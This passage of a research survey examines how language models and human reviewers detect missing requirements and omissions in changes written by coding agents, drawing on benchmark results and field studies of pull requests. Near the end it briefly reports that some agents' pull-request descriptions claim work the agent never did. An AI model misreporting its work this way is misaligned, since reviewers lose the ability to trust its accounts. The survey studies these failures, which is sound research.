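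The estimates worked well when the records failed for different reasons. In a test on real software, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that delivered two kinds of log, so both logs lost actions at the same time. An estimate based on those two logs alone was right in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the actions had changed by the end of each run raised the number of correct estimates to 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons. If all of them were counted as failures, the estimate would still have been right in 90 percent of runs.

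For code review, the equivalent might be to compare the defects found by people reading a change with those found by people using the finished feature. A user who tries to lock an intruder out of an account can notice that the intruder is still signed in without reading the diff. But this would help only if users tried that situation, and it would take much longer than asking a model to read the diff again.

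## Benchmarks of language models on incomplete requirements

Adding a second model reviewer helps little if neither model notices what is missing. Researchers have tested how well language models notice it, but their benchmarks cover three different tasks. The password-reset request can illustrate them:

| Task | Example of the gap | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that one requirement lacks a detail | "The link stops working after a while" gives no time limit | Experts mark the flaws in each requirement, and researchers compare the model's answers with theirs |
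| Notice that a whole requirement is absent | No requirement mentions open sessions | Researchers withhold part of a specification and check whether the model suggests its content |
| Notice that a task is too thin to act on | "Fix the password reset" | Researchers shorten a task and check whether the agent asks a question |

A model can be good at spotting vague wording, noticing missing requirements or asking for clarification, and poor at the other two. It can find a vague time limit in a password-reset requirement from the wording alone, but to notice that the requirement omits open sessions, it needs some idea of why people reset passwords. An agent may also recognise that "Fix the password reset" gives too little detail and start coding anyway.

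### Answer keys from deleted text

To score a model, researchers need a list of the right answers. Experts can compile one by reading real documents, but they overlook things and disagree with each other. Researchers can avoid both problems by deleting content from a document themselves, because they then know exactly what is missing.

Somebody had already thought of the deleted content, which is a drawback this method shares with planted defects. The remaining text may also contain clues to what was deleted. If researchers delete the single-use rule for reset links but another requirement mentions "used links", a model can infer the rule from it.

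Deleting text can also leave a document unlike one a person would write. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten reports of software problems, then compared the shortened reports with ones that lacked detail from the start. The naturally sparse reports had more code snippets, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. The shortened ones were stripped more thoroughly, so they should be easier to recognise as incomplete.

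Finally, a deletion may not matter, because an agent can sometimes work out the missing detail or do without it. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, therefore has agents attempt each task after the deletion and counts the missing information as critical only if they consistently fail.

### Details missing from one requirement

The largest recent test of models on individual requirements dates from September 2026. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, took 13 requirements for a small robotic manipulator on the International Space Station. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, judged each requirement against criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering, such as whether it was unambiguous, correct and complete. They agreed on 30 issues. Ten models then judged the same requirements 100 times each, with a description of the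 project to hand:

| Model | Released | Issues found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% |
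| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% |

The study's abstract seems to combine the figures of two models. It says the best Anthropic model found a median of 47 percent of the issues and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the places without one. In the detailed results, the best Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrongly flagged 11 percent but found only 33 percent of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 47 percent and wrongly flagged 24 percent.

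In a typical run, Opus 4.7 found 10 of the 30 issues and raised about as many false alarms. It found anywhere from 13 to 50 percent of the issues depending on the run, so a single run is a poor guide to what the model can find. The models did better on 20 weaker requirements written by students with no training in the subject, presumably because the flaws were more obvious. GPT-5 found 61 percent of the issues there and wrongly flagged only 3 percent.

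Very little of this concerns omissions, since the published rates imply that only 2 of the 30 issues were about completeness. The median false-alarm rate for that criterion was 9 percent, which with 13 requirements can only be 1 false alarm among 11 complete requirements, leaving 2 incomplete. Opus 4.7 found one of the two in a typical run, but sometimes neither and sometimes both. It did worse on correctness, which means that a requirement accurately reflects the need behind it, typically finding one issue in nine. Judging correctness, like judging completeness, means comparing the requirement with something outside it.

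The study didn't test whether models can detect requirements that are missing entirely. Shefa and colleagues had both the evaluators and the models judge each requirement separately, so a model that detected a missing requirement would have received no credit for it.

*Demystifying Feature Requests* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) covers requests that users submitted for the Android apps of Mastodon, a social network, and Signal, a messaging service. Two annotators read 100 requests and judged 57 of them incomplete. One user, for example, asked Mastodon to group notifications about popular posts but didn't specify how many names to display. The annotators' agreement on whether anything was missing ranged from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.87 across three batches, so their judgments are a somewhat uncertain answer key.

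The researchers then asked GPT-4o to list what each request lacked, or to report that nothing was missing. Without examples to learn from, the model must have called all 70 test requests incomplete. It caught all 40 incomplete requests, but only 57.1 percent of the requests it flagged were incomplete, which matches their share of the test set. Giving it six examples barely helped.

GPT-4o's lists of missing information also had little in common with the annotators'. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity between whole lists was 0.14 without examples and at most 0.22 with them. Some of the model's suggestions may still have been reasonable, because a short request can lack many things and the annotators may not have listed them all.

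In the space-station test, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. It typically found no issues and had a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, which is what a model would score by marking all 13 requirements "no issues". (Every requirement had at least one issue, so each such answer counted as a false alarm.) Although GPT-4o is long out of date, its results still show that the instructions and answer format can matter as much as the model's ability, because it flagged everything in one test and typically nothing in the other. A benchmark that reports only the share of incomplete requirements found would have given GPT-4o a perfect score on the feature requests.

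### Requirements missing from the whole set

To notice that a requirement is absent, a reader needs a source of ideas outside the document. Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023), in *Improving Requirements Completeness*, tried using a language model as that source. Their model was BERT, an early and very small one trained to fill in blanked-out words. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but it has an unusually clear test. It works like this:

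1. Blank out a word in a requirement and have BERT suggest 15 words to fill the gap. Repeat this for other words and requirements.
2. Discard suggestions that already appear in the document, along with very common words.
3. Use a classifier to remove suggestions that look irrelevant, based partly on Wikipedia articles about the same subject.
4. Give the remaining words to a person as hints about what the document may lack.

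In one example, the system must warn someone if a connectivity issue cuts off three or more users. When the word "connectivity" was hidden, BERT's suggestions for it included "network" and "traffic". Both words appear in a requirement about monitoring network traffic that the researchers had withheld, so an analyst who saw them might think of the missing requirement.

Luitel and colleagues tested the method on 40 real specifications. They withheld part of each one and calculated two scores:

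coverage = withheld terms that a suggestion matched ÷ all new terms in the withheld part

accuracy = suggestions that matched a withheld term ÷ all suggestions

These were the average results on the 20 specifications they had kept for the final test, before the classifier removed anything:

| Share of the specification withheld | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 40% | 12% |
| A tenth | 39% | 2% |

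The second row is more realistic, because few projects omit half their requirements. BERT's suggestions still pointed to two in five missing terms, but a person would have to read about 44 suggestions to find each relevant one. The strictest classifier raised accuracy to about 8 percent, or one relevant suggestion in 12. When half the specification was missing, the same classifier raised accuracy to nearly 50 percent but cut coverage to about 20 percent. BERT outperformed simpler sources of suggestions, including lists of synonyms and of words typical of the subject.

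These scores could understate or overstate BERT's usefulness. If BERT suggested something useful that the specification's writers had also forgotten, it counted as noise. But a matching word only hints at the missing requirement. The word "traffic" doesn't specify that the system should monitor traffic separately for each application, and the researchers didn't test whether people could work out the requirement from the word.

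Newer models can write whole requirements. *ReqBrain* (2025) describes a model trained to generate them. One measure of their quality is whether they are missing from a given specification. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (April 2025), a research agenda, still listed finding missing requirements as an open challenge.

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (June 2026) avoids artificial deletions. Its tool reads interviews with a system's future users and infers needs they didn't state. At the company eSentire, experts judged that 75 percent of the inferred requirements could save time. This is encouraging, but a requirement can save time without being necessary, and the study covers only a few interviews at one organisation. It also can't show how many unstated needs the tool missed, because there is no deleted section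 to serve as the answer key. Fagan's efficiency formula has a similar problem, since its denominator is the total number of defects, which is also unknown.

*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, October 2026) contains 312 requirements annotated with 847 hidden assumptions about matters such as expected performance and operating conditions. These omissions are more natural than those made by deleting sentences, since the requirements seem clear and reasonable as written. But at an average of 2.7 assumptions per requirement, a project with 300 requirements would have to review about 800, many of them probably harmless. A useful tool would therefore also have to rank them by importance.

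### Tasks too thin to act on

A coding agent usually receives a short request instead of a specification, and it can ask the user for missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents ask. They used 500 reports of real problems in Python projects, all of which human annotators had judged detailed enough to solve. They gave an agent either the full report or a shortened version and recorded whether it asked the user anything in its first three turns. Ideally, it would ask about every shortened report and none of the full ones.

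They also varied the instructions. A neutral prompt let the agent ask if anything was unclear. A moderate one told it to check that it had all the necessary information before proceeding, and a strong one told it that asking questions was critical to success. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the agent asked about a short report and the second is how often it asked about a full one:

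| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These scores are from 2025 and all six models are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask far more often, but about full and short reports alike, so it got no better at telling them apart. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects under the strong prompt, reaching an overall accuracy of 89 percent, where guessing would give 50. Qwen 3 Coder solved about as many fully described problems as Sonnet 4 but never asked, so programming skill doesn't guarantee that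 an agent will ask.

Asking questions helped the agents. When all of them had to ask, Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems from the short reports as from the full ones. Llama solved only 54 percent as many, partly because its questions were too general. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per problem, compared with six for Qwen.

The simulated user limits what this shows about omissions, because it was another language model that answered only from the full report. If an agent asked about something the report's author had never considered, the user replied that it didn't have the information. For example, asking whether a password reset in the web shop should end open sessions would have gained an agent nothing in this benchmark, even though it is an excellent question.

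Ambig-SWE also measures only whether an agent asks a question, so an agent that noticed a gap and stated a sensible assumption would count as having missed it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), a study of research agents, separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of having noticed a gap. A stated assumption is valuable to a reviewer because it gives them a specific claim to question, such as "I assumed that other devices stay signed in" in a pull request. Silent assumptions, which give the reviewer no such claim, were the most common way for code agents to fail in the benchmark *ClarEval* (March 2026) when they had only one turn.

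Missing information may be harder for agents to handle than ambiguous wording. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its text, while nothing in the text points to missing information. Results from *AM-Bench* (October 2026) are consistent with this. Agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when part of the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. *AM-Bench* also estimates that if agents had received the information they asked for, they would have succeeded 5 points more often with missing goals than with ambiguous ones.

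Asking questions helped much less when context was missing. The estimated deficit in success shrank by only 3.1 points, to 5.3, and the 33.6-point gap in following the task's constraints hardly changed. Perhaps agents can tell when they don't know what the user wants, but have no reason to ask about a constraint they don't know exists, as with the open sessions.

### Finding deleted lines with the full text to hand

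*AbsenceBench* is easier in principle than any of these tasks, because the model sees the complete text and only has to compare the two versions. Fu and colleagues used poems and lists of numbers as well as diffs, and removed about a tenth of the lines. These were the F1 scores of three of the stronger models in June 2025:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Diffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 95% | 31% |
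| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 58% | 36% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. For each word, the model compares that word with "keys" from the other words and draws information from the ones that match. A deleted line has no key in the shortened copy, so the model has nothing there to attend to. Placeholders would help because they provide a key where the line is missing.

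This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The deleted line is still in the full copy, so a model could check whether each line there also appears in the shortened copy. A gap in a list of numbers has no key either, yet Gemini found nearly all of those gaps and less than a third of the ones in diffs. Even with a placeholder at every gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored only 65 percent on diffs, up from 36. Something else must make diffs difficult, perhaps that many lines of code look alike. Placeholders also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help a human reader too.

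*AbsenceBench* varied the share of deleted lines and found that models tended to do worse with fewer deletions, especially in poems and lists of numbers. This is discouraging for reviewers, since a nearly finished change may lack only one or two lines. But a simple program can solve the whole benchmark by comparing the original with the edited copy, and a coding agent can run such a program. *AbsenceBench* doesn't test the harder problem of finding an omission without a complete copy to compare against.

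*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), a study of models that check AI-written clinical notes, accepts the attention explanation but adds that placeholders don't help a real reviewer, because anyone who knows where to put one has already found the omission. The best instructions found by an automatic search told the judge to list items and check for each one, so that every possible omission became something to look for. Checking the password-reset diff against each requirement in turn works the same way, but it can't reveal the open sessions because no requirement mentions them.

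## Benchmarks and field data on omissions in agent-written changes

Those benchmarks test whether a model can find gaps in a text that somebody else wrote. Coding agents also create omissions when they return a change that covers only part of a complete request. On one set of benchmark tasks, about half of an agent's attempts ended this way. Model reviewers tested on some of these changes missed most of the defects when they saw only the diff. Nobody seems to have measured how many omissions human reviewers would catch.

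### How often agents leave out required behaviour

The most direct count comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems reported in open-source Python projects. The problems came from SWE-bench, a benchmark with official tests for each problem, which the agent doesn't see. Some of the tests fail on the original program and should pass after a correct repair, while others already pass and should keep passing. Guo and colleagues ran these tests on every patch, and did the same for a smaller set of attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

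| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 53 | 15 |
| Omission | 76 | 33 |
| Regression | 9 | 1 |
| No code change | 16 | 10 |
| Total | 154 | 59 |

Of GPT-5.4's 101 failures, 76 were omissions, which the study describes as a missing branch, implementation or check. Among the attempts that changed any code, 55 percent of GPT-5.4's and 67 percent of Gemini's omitted something.

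These figures may be too high, because the label seems to depend on which tests fail. A patch that attempts the required behaviour and gets it wrong would then count as an omission. In one case, the agent added the check that the problem report asked for, but the check let the number 1 through. Other classification schemes could call that check wrong instead of missing. The figures could also be too low, since the official tests can't reveal an omission that nobody wrote a test for.

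### Why the benchmark doesn't give an everyday rate

The benchmark results don't establish that half of all agent-written changes omit something. Benchmarks need tasks that some agents fail, because a task that every agent solves can't show which agent is better. SWE-bench also consists of repairs to established projects, whereas developers give agents many easier jobs. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that projects merged 84 percent of the documentation changes but only 64 percent of the bug fixes. Merging doesn't prove that a change is complete, but the gap suggests that results on bug fixes are a poor guide to other work.

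The results by Guo and colleagues also vary between sets of tasks. One agent omitted something in 55 percent of its patches on one set and in none on another. On problems in nine other programming languages, GPT-5.4 produced 38 patches, all of which passed the official tests, and changed no code in its other 40 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 changed no code in 97 of its 120 attempts at Python problems, and its 23 patches all passed.

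The limits on the agents probably explain some of the empty submissions. In one, Claude spent all twelve permitted turns reading and searching. In practice, a developer could let the agent continue or ask it to finish an incomplete change. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models probably omit less.

Other studies of agents' failures report much smaller shares of omissions, partly because they sort failures differently:

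- *Lingxi* (2025) examined 20 failed patches and classed 6 as incomplete fixes.
- *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) grouped a model judge's reasons for rejecting patches. Incomplete implementation accounted for 7.3 percent, and failure to address the root cause for 26.6 percent.
- *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives a primary cause for each of 263 failures. In 4.9 percent, the agent left out a branch that the requirements had disclosed.

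That last figure would rise to 26.6 percent if it included the failures in which the agent wrote code but didn't connect it to the part of the program that users reach. A missing connection is arguably an omission, since users can't open the feature without it.

Long conversations seem to be one cause of incomplete changes. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a taxonomy based partly on developers' conversations with models, includes 50 cases in which the code lacked some of the required functionality, often because the model had dropped a requirement over several turns. It therefore advises developers to check each new change against the earlier requirements as well as the latest one. A reviewer who compares the diff only with the last message would miss such an omission.

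### Gaps in the models' reasoning

Some omissions may begin before the model writes any code. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had six models solve 100 programming tasks and write out their reasoning in numbered steps. The researchers recruited 21 people to judge the results, three per task. These raters listed each task's requirements, marked whether the reasoning addressed each one, and looked for unnecessary steps and breaks in logic.

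Incompleteness was the most common problem, affecting 44.5 percent of the 600 pieces of reasoning. Most often, the reasoning did not cover unusual inputs or conditions, such as a missing file or an empty value (32.2 percent of the total). In other cases, the model overlooked something stated in the task. One task was to write a program that doubles every number in some data, including numbers inside longer strings. The model planned to double strings that were entirely numeric, but its plan had no step for numbers surrounded by other text.

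The raters had instructions to list any unusual cases the model had missed, which probably raised the count. Some of those cases may not have been requirements. For one task, the model was faulted for not checking a table for missing columns, although the task description didn't include that check.

Incomplete reasoning also didn't reliably lead to a wrong program. Completeness was only weakly correlated with failure, at −0.10 for ordinary tasks and −0.22 for hard ones. A model can leave a step out of its explanation and still write the code for it. All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

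### Model reviewers with only the diff

Guo and colleagues next tested whether weaker models could review the agents' patches. Each reviewer received the problem report and some evidence about the patch, then answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". Each reviewer judged each patch five times, and the majority answer counted. The study reports how many defective patches each reviewer rejected and its over-rejection, the share of acceptable patches it rejected.

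The first tests used 32 attempts on the web framework Django, of which 21 were acceptable patches and 11 were defective submissions, including 9 omissions. When reviewers saw only the diff, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught 3 of the 11 defective submissions (27 percent). The other two defective submissions were a regression and an empty submission, so GPT-4.1 may have caught only one omission. Reviewers who saw only the diff rejected almost no acceptable patches, mainly because they accepted nearly everything.

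In a separate test, when given only the diff, Llama approved 64 of 137 submissions that contained no code. GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 126 of the 137.

Even when given the full record of the agent's work to review, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17 percent of omissions. The record contains the agent's steps and its own summary, so a reviewer still has to work out what the agent didn't do.

### Telling the reviewer what may be missing

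Model reviewers caught many more omissions when a hint named the missing item. Guo and colleagues deleted one branch from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 8 of the 15 omissions without the hint and all 15 with it, while Llama went from 1 to 15. An empty section in the same format didn't produce the gain, so the content of the hint must have mattered. The hint works much like the placeholders in *AbsenceBench*.

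But every patch in that test was defective and every hint was true, so a reviewer that accepted every warning would also have scored 100 percent.

Real reviews have no such reliable hints. For the Django patches, the researchers used software to organise the changed code, list the requirements and suggest what might be missing, and they didn't check the suggestions. With these notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 10 of the 11 defective patches (91 percent), but also 18 of the 21 acceptable ones (86 percent). The notes had mostly made it reject more patches of both kinds. A rejection also counts as a catch whatever the reason for it, so GPT-4.1 may have rejected some of the 10 without identifying the actual defect.

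By one measure, GPT-4.1 was better at telling good patches from bad ones without the notes. From the diff alone, it rejected 27 percent of the defective submissions and almost none of the good patches, a gap of about 27 percentage points. With the notes, the gap was only 5 points. These are small samples, but the results on another 122 attempts were similar:

| Reviewer | Defects caught with unchecked notes | Over-rejection with unchecked notes | Defects caught with official test results | Over-rejection with official test results |
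|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, no reviewer's catch rate exceeded its over-rejection rate by more than 10 points. Rejecting patches at random would give a gap of zero, so the notes were close to useless for deciding which patches to reject. Larger models weren't consistently better.

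### What official and generated tests add

For the last two columns, Guo and colleagues gave the reviewers the results of the official tests, the same tests that determined which patches counted as defective. They also told the reviewers to reject a patch if the relevant tests had failed. The perfect scores therefore show that a model can act on a clear test result. They present these scores as an upper limit on what better evidence could achieve.

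Some reviewers still misread the test results. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama rejected 10. For one patch, all five of its answers were "reject", even though one quoted the line showing that the tests had passed. The study sensibly recommends that a simple program act on clear test results, without asking a model to interpret them.

A real project doesn't have official tests for a change that nobody has made before. The researchers therefore built a review process that writes its own:

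1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if the patch causes an error that software can detect without running the program.
3. Have a language model write a test for the requested behaviour, and keep the test only if it fails on the original program. Run it on the patched program, then accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
4. Send any patch that remains undecided to Llama 3.1 8B, which can answer "uncertain".

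The third step discards tests that pass on the original program because they can't show that the patch added anything.

On 121 attempts by GPT-5.4, the process caught 76 percent of the defects but rejected 66 percent of the acceptable patches. The published rates imply that it accepted only about 4 of the 32 acceptable patches and left 7 undecided. A third of its decisions were wrong. Rejecting every patch would have been wrong only 26 percent of the time, because most were defective. On the Gemini patches, it caught 80 percent of the defects and rejected 67 percent of the acceptable patches.

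The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 attempts. The process rejected 21 acceptable patches, and 19 of those rejections came from Llama in the last step. A stronger model in that step might do considerably better.

The generated tests weren't very informative, however. Of the patches that passed one, 30 percent were acceptable, compared with 26 percent of all submissions. Of those that failed one, 82 percent were defective, compared with 74 percent overall. One problem was that the tests had omissions too. One test covered only part of the required behaviour, so the process accepted a patch that failed the official tests.

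### Reviewer models the study did not try

The main comparison included only the six reviewers in the table, all of which are now old. The test with deleted branches also included GPT-4 Turbo. The study didn't test any Claude, Gemini, or GPT-5 series models as reviewers. Its percentages therefore don't show what a current model would miss.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives a better idea of how newer models perform. Its AI reviewers could explore the project and run experiments before writing their findings. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had found before merging a pull request and 64.2 percent of those found only afterwards. A finding counted if it was among the reviewer's first five comments.

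These results are encouraging, but they cover bugs of all kinds, and the rate for omissions could be lower. They also include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. Models scored lower on bugs found after merging, which suggests that they have more trouble with defects that human reviewers also missed. Many omissions may be among those defects.

### How many agent-written changes get human review

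A person can catch an omission only by looking at the change. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews recorded on GitHub, a site where projects host code and review changes. They used AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests, and limited it to fairly popular projects. They also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both:

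| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Only 16 percent of the agent-written pull requests had a human reviewer. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of each. The low overall figure may therefore have more to do with which projects use agents than with how reviewers treat an agent's work. A developer may also inspect a change before opening the pull request, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody read it.

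In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, 26 percent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2 percent of those on human-written changes. The remaining comments include short messages such as "thanks", which the study didn't separate from careful reviews.

Other studies also give mixed results on whether agents' changes get less attention:

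- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2 percent of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9 percent of people's.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects and found that the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.
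- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, but AI-written ones were no less likely to get one.

The company's experience suggests that the number of changes may matter more than who wrote them. As agents produce more code, people have less time to review anyone's work.

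*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the only human in the discussion is often the person who gave the agent its task. That person knows what they asked for, so they are well placed to notice a requirement the agent skipped, but not one they forgot to include.

In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63 percent of developers said they compared an agent's output with the requirements, and 56 percent said they inspected the diff. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. These answers are self-reported and can't show how thoroughly developers make the comparison.

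### What reviewers raise

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. The largest was functionality and logic, with 38.5 percent of the comments, followed by code restructuring (14 percent), documentation (11.4 percent) and style (10.3 percent). None of the themes separates missing functionality from faulty functionality.

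The study doesn't describe removing comments by AI reviewers, which wrote 72 percent of the review comments that Duma and colleagues counted in the same collection. Its findings may therefore reflect what models raise as much as what people raise.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, classified a sample of 340 human comments on agent-written pull requests that projects had accepted. Functional problems accounted for 24.9 percent of comments by the projects' most active developers and 18.3 percent of those by other developers. These problems included functionality that was "missing or implemented incorrectly", but also others such as faulty logic, so missing functionality accounted for at most a quarter of the comments, and probably much less. More than half of the comments from each group of developers were about making the code easier to maintain.

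Studies of rejected pull requests count incomplete work but find very little of it. Ehsani and colleagues looked for the main reason behind 600 rejections, which was an incomplete implementation in 15 cases and an incorrect one in 19. Far more often, the pull request duplicated other work (142) or failed automated checks (99). Another 228 had no meaningful human review.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes. It recorded 2 as leaving out key functionality and 17 as "incorrect or incomplete", and found no clear reason for the rejection of 151. Missing explanations are common in this research. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9 percent of the rejected pull requests sampled had no clear feedback.

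Incomplete work was the recorded reason for only 2 or 3 percent of the rejections that Ehsani and colleagues studied, while half of GPT-5.4's benchmark attempts were omissions. The two figures are compatible because the benchmark runs tests on every patch, while the rejection studies count only the omissions that a reviewer noticed, considered serious enough to reject the change, and mentioned in writing. If the reviewer overlooks an omission, the project may merge the change, which then never appears in a study of rejections. Projects merged 71 percent of the agents' pull requests in the collection, and Cynthia and colleagues found that developers left about three quarters of the accepted ones unmodified.

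### Longer discussions

When people do review agents' code, they may discuss it at greater length than human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments about agent-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3 percent) involved a person reviewing an agent's code, so the estimate depends on a small part of the data.

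*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that AI-written pull requests at one company received about 9 percent more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The studies count different things, since people can exchange several comments without changing the code. Both results are consistent with reviewers having more questions about an agent's work.

Neither result shows that reviewers find more omissions. A long discussion could mean that the reviewer noticed a missing requirement, that the code was hard to understand, or that the agent kept misreading instructions. Testing the first explanation would require classifying the extra comments by topic.

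### Experiments on human detection

There seems to be no published experiment that measures how many omissions people detect in agent-written code.

*Looks Fine to Me* comes closest. Participants ask a coding agent to write a function and then decide whether to accept the result. The researchers control whether the code is correct, has a defect that the automated checks reveal, or has a silent defect that they miss. Each participant sees all three conditions, in varying order. Participants can read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs, and ask the agent questions.

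This is a good design for measuring whether people notice hidden defects. But the silent defects include both omissions, such as the ignored refunds, and errors of commission, such as the wrong comparison between class times. A single detection rate for both kinds wouldn't show which is harder to find. Each task also involves one function, while a real pull request may change many files.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which participants choose between security patches, learn whether a person or a language model supposedly wrote each one, and can then change their choice. The experiment can show whether people distrust a patch because of its author, but not whether they would notice that it lacks a necessary check.

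## Whether the reading techniques carry over to agent-written diffs

Nobody seems to have tested defect-based or perspective-based reading on changes written by coding agents. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on guided code review and from comparing the conditions in the original experiments with those of an ordinary pull request. It suggests that the tester's perspective is most worth keeping. A reviewer who writes tests from the request before reading the code has a reasonable chance of noticing a requirement the agent skipped, if the request is specific enough to test.

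### What the techniques need

| In the original experiments | In the review of an agent's change |
|---|---|
| A specification that should be complete | A diff, which shows only what changed, and a request that may be one sentence long |
| A reader who follows a procedure or builds something, such as a set of tests | A reader who usually does neither |
| Three readers with different roles | Often one reader, or none |
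| Up to two hours for 24 to 31 pages | Whatever time the reviewer can spare |

These techniques are poorly suited to the diff itself. A pump controller's specification is defective if it has no start-up rule, but a diff may omit the rule because the program already has it in a file the agent didn't touch. The reader therefore has to apply the techniques to the request and then check the whole changed program against it, much as the Bosch developers compared C code with its specification.

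Building something is easier with code than with a specification. A reviewer can run tests on the changed program, whereas a reader who writes tests for a cash-machine specification can only think through what would happen. Laitenberger and colleagues criticise checklists for not requiring readers to document their analysis. Tests document the reviewer's analysis, and the project can keep using them after the review.

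A lone reviewer could probably read from one perspective without missing much, because Regnell and colleagues found no significant difference between the defects that reviewers detected when reading as users, designers or testers. A bigger problem is that the lone reviewer is often the person who wrote the request, and when reading as a user may again miss a requirement they left out of the request.

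Time is a problem mainly for large changes. The original readers had four to five minutes per page. At that pace, and with 50 lines to a page, a 160-line change would take about 15 minutes, which is not unusual for a code review. A 490-line change would take 40 to 50 minutes. Reading the surrounding code would add to that.

An agent's change also comes with the agent's own summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that descriptions can understate a change or mention work the agent never did. Only 1.7 percent of the descriptions were highly inconsistent with the code, but those pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge. A description can also match the code perfectly when both omit the same requirement. Still, in one test by Guo and colleagues, agents' reports on their own work revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers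 had introduced. It seems sensible to read the summary, but only after listing what the request requires.

### Experiments on guided code review

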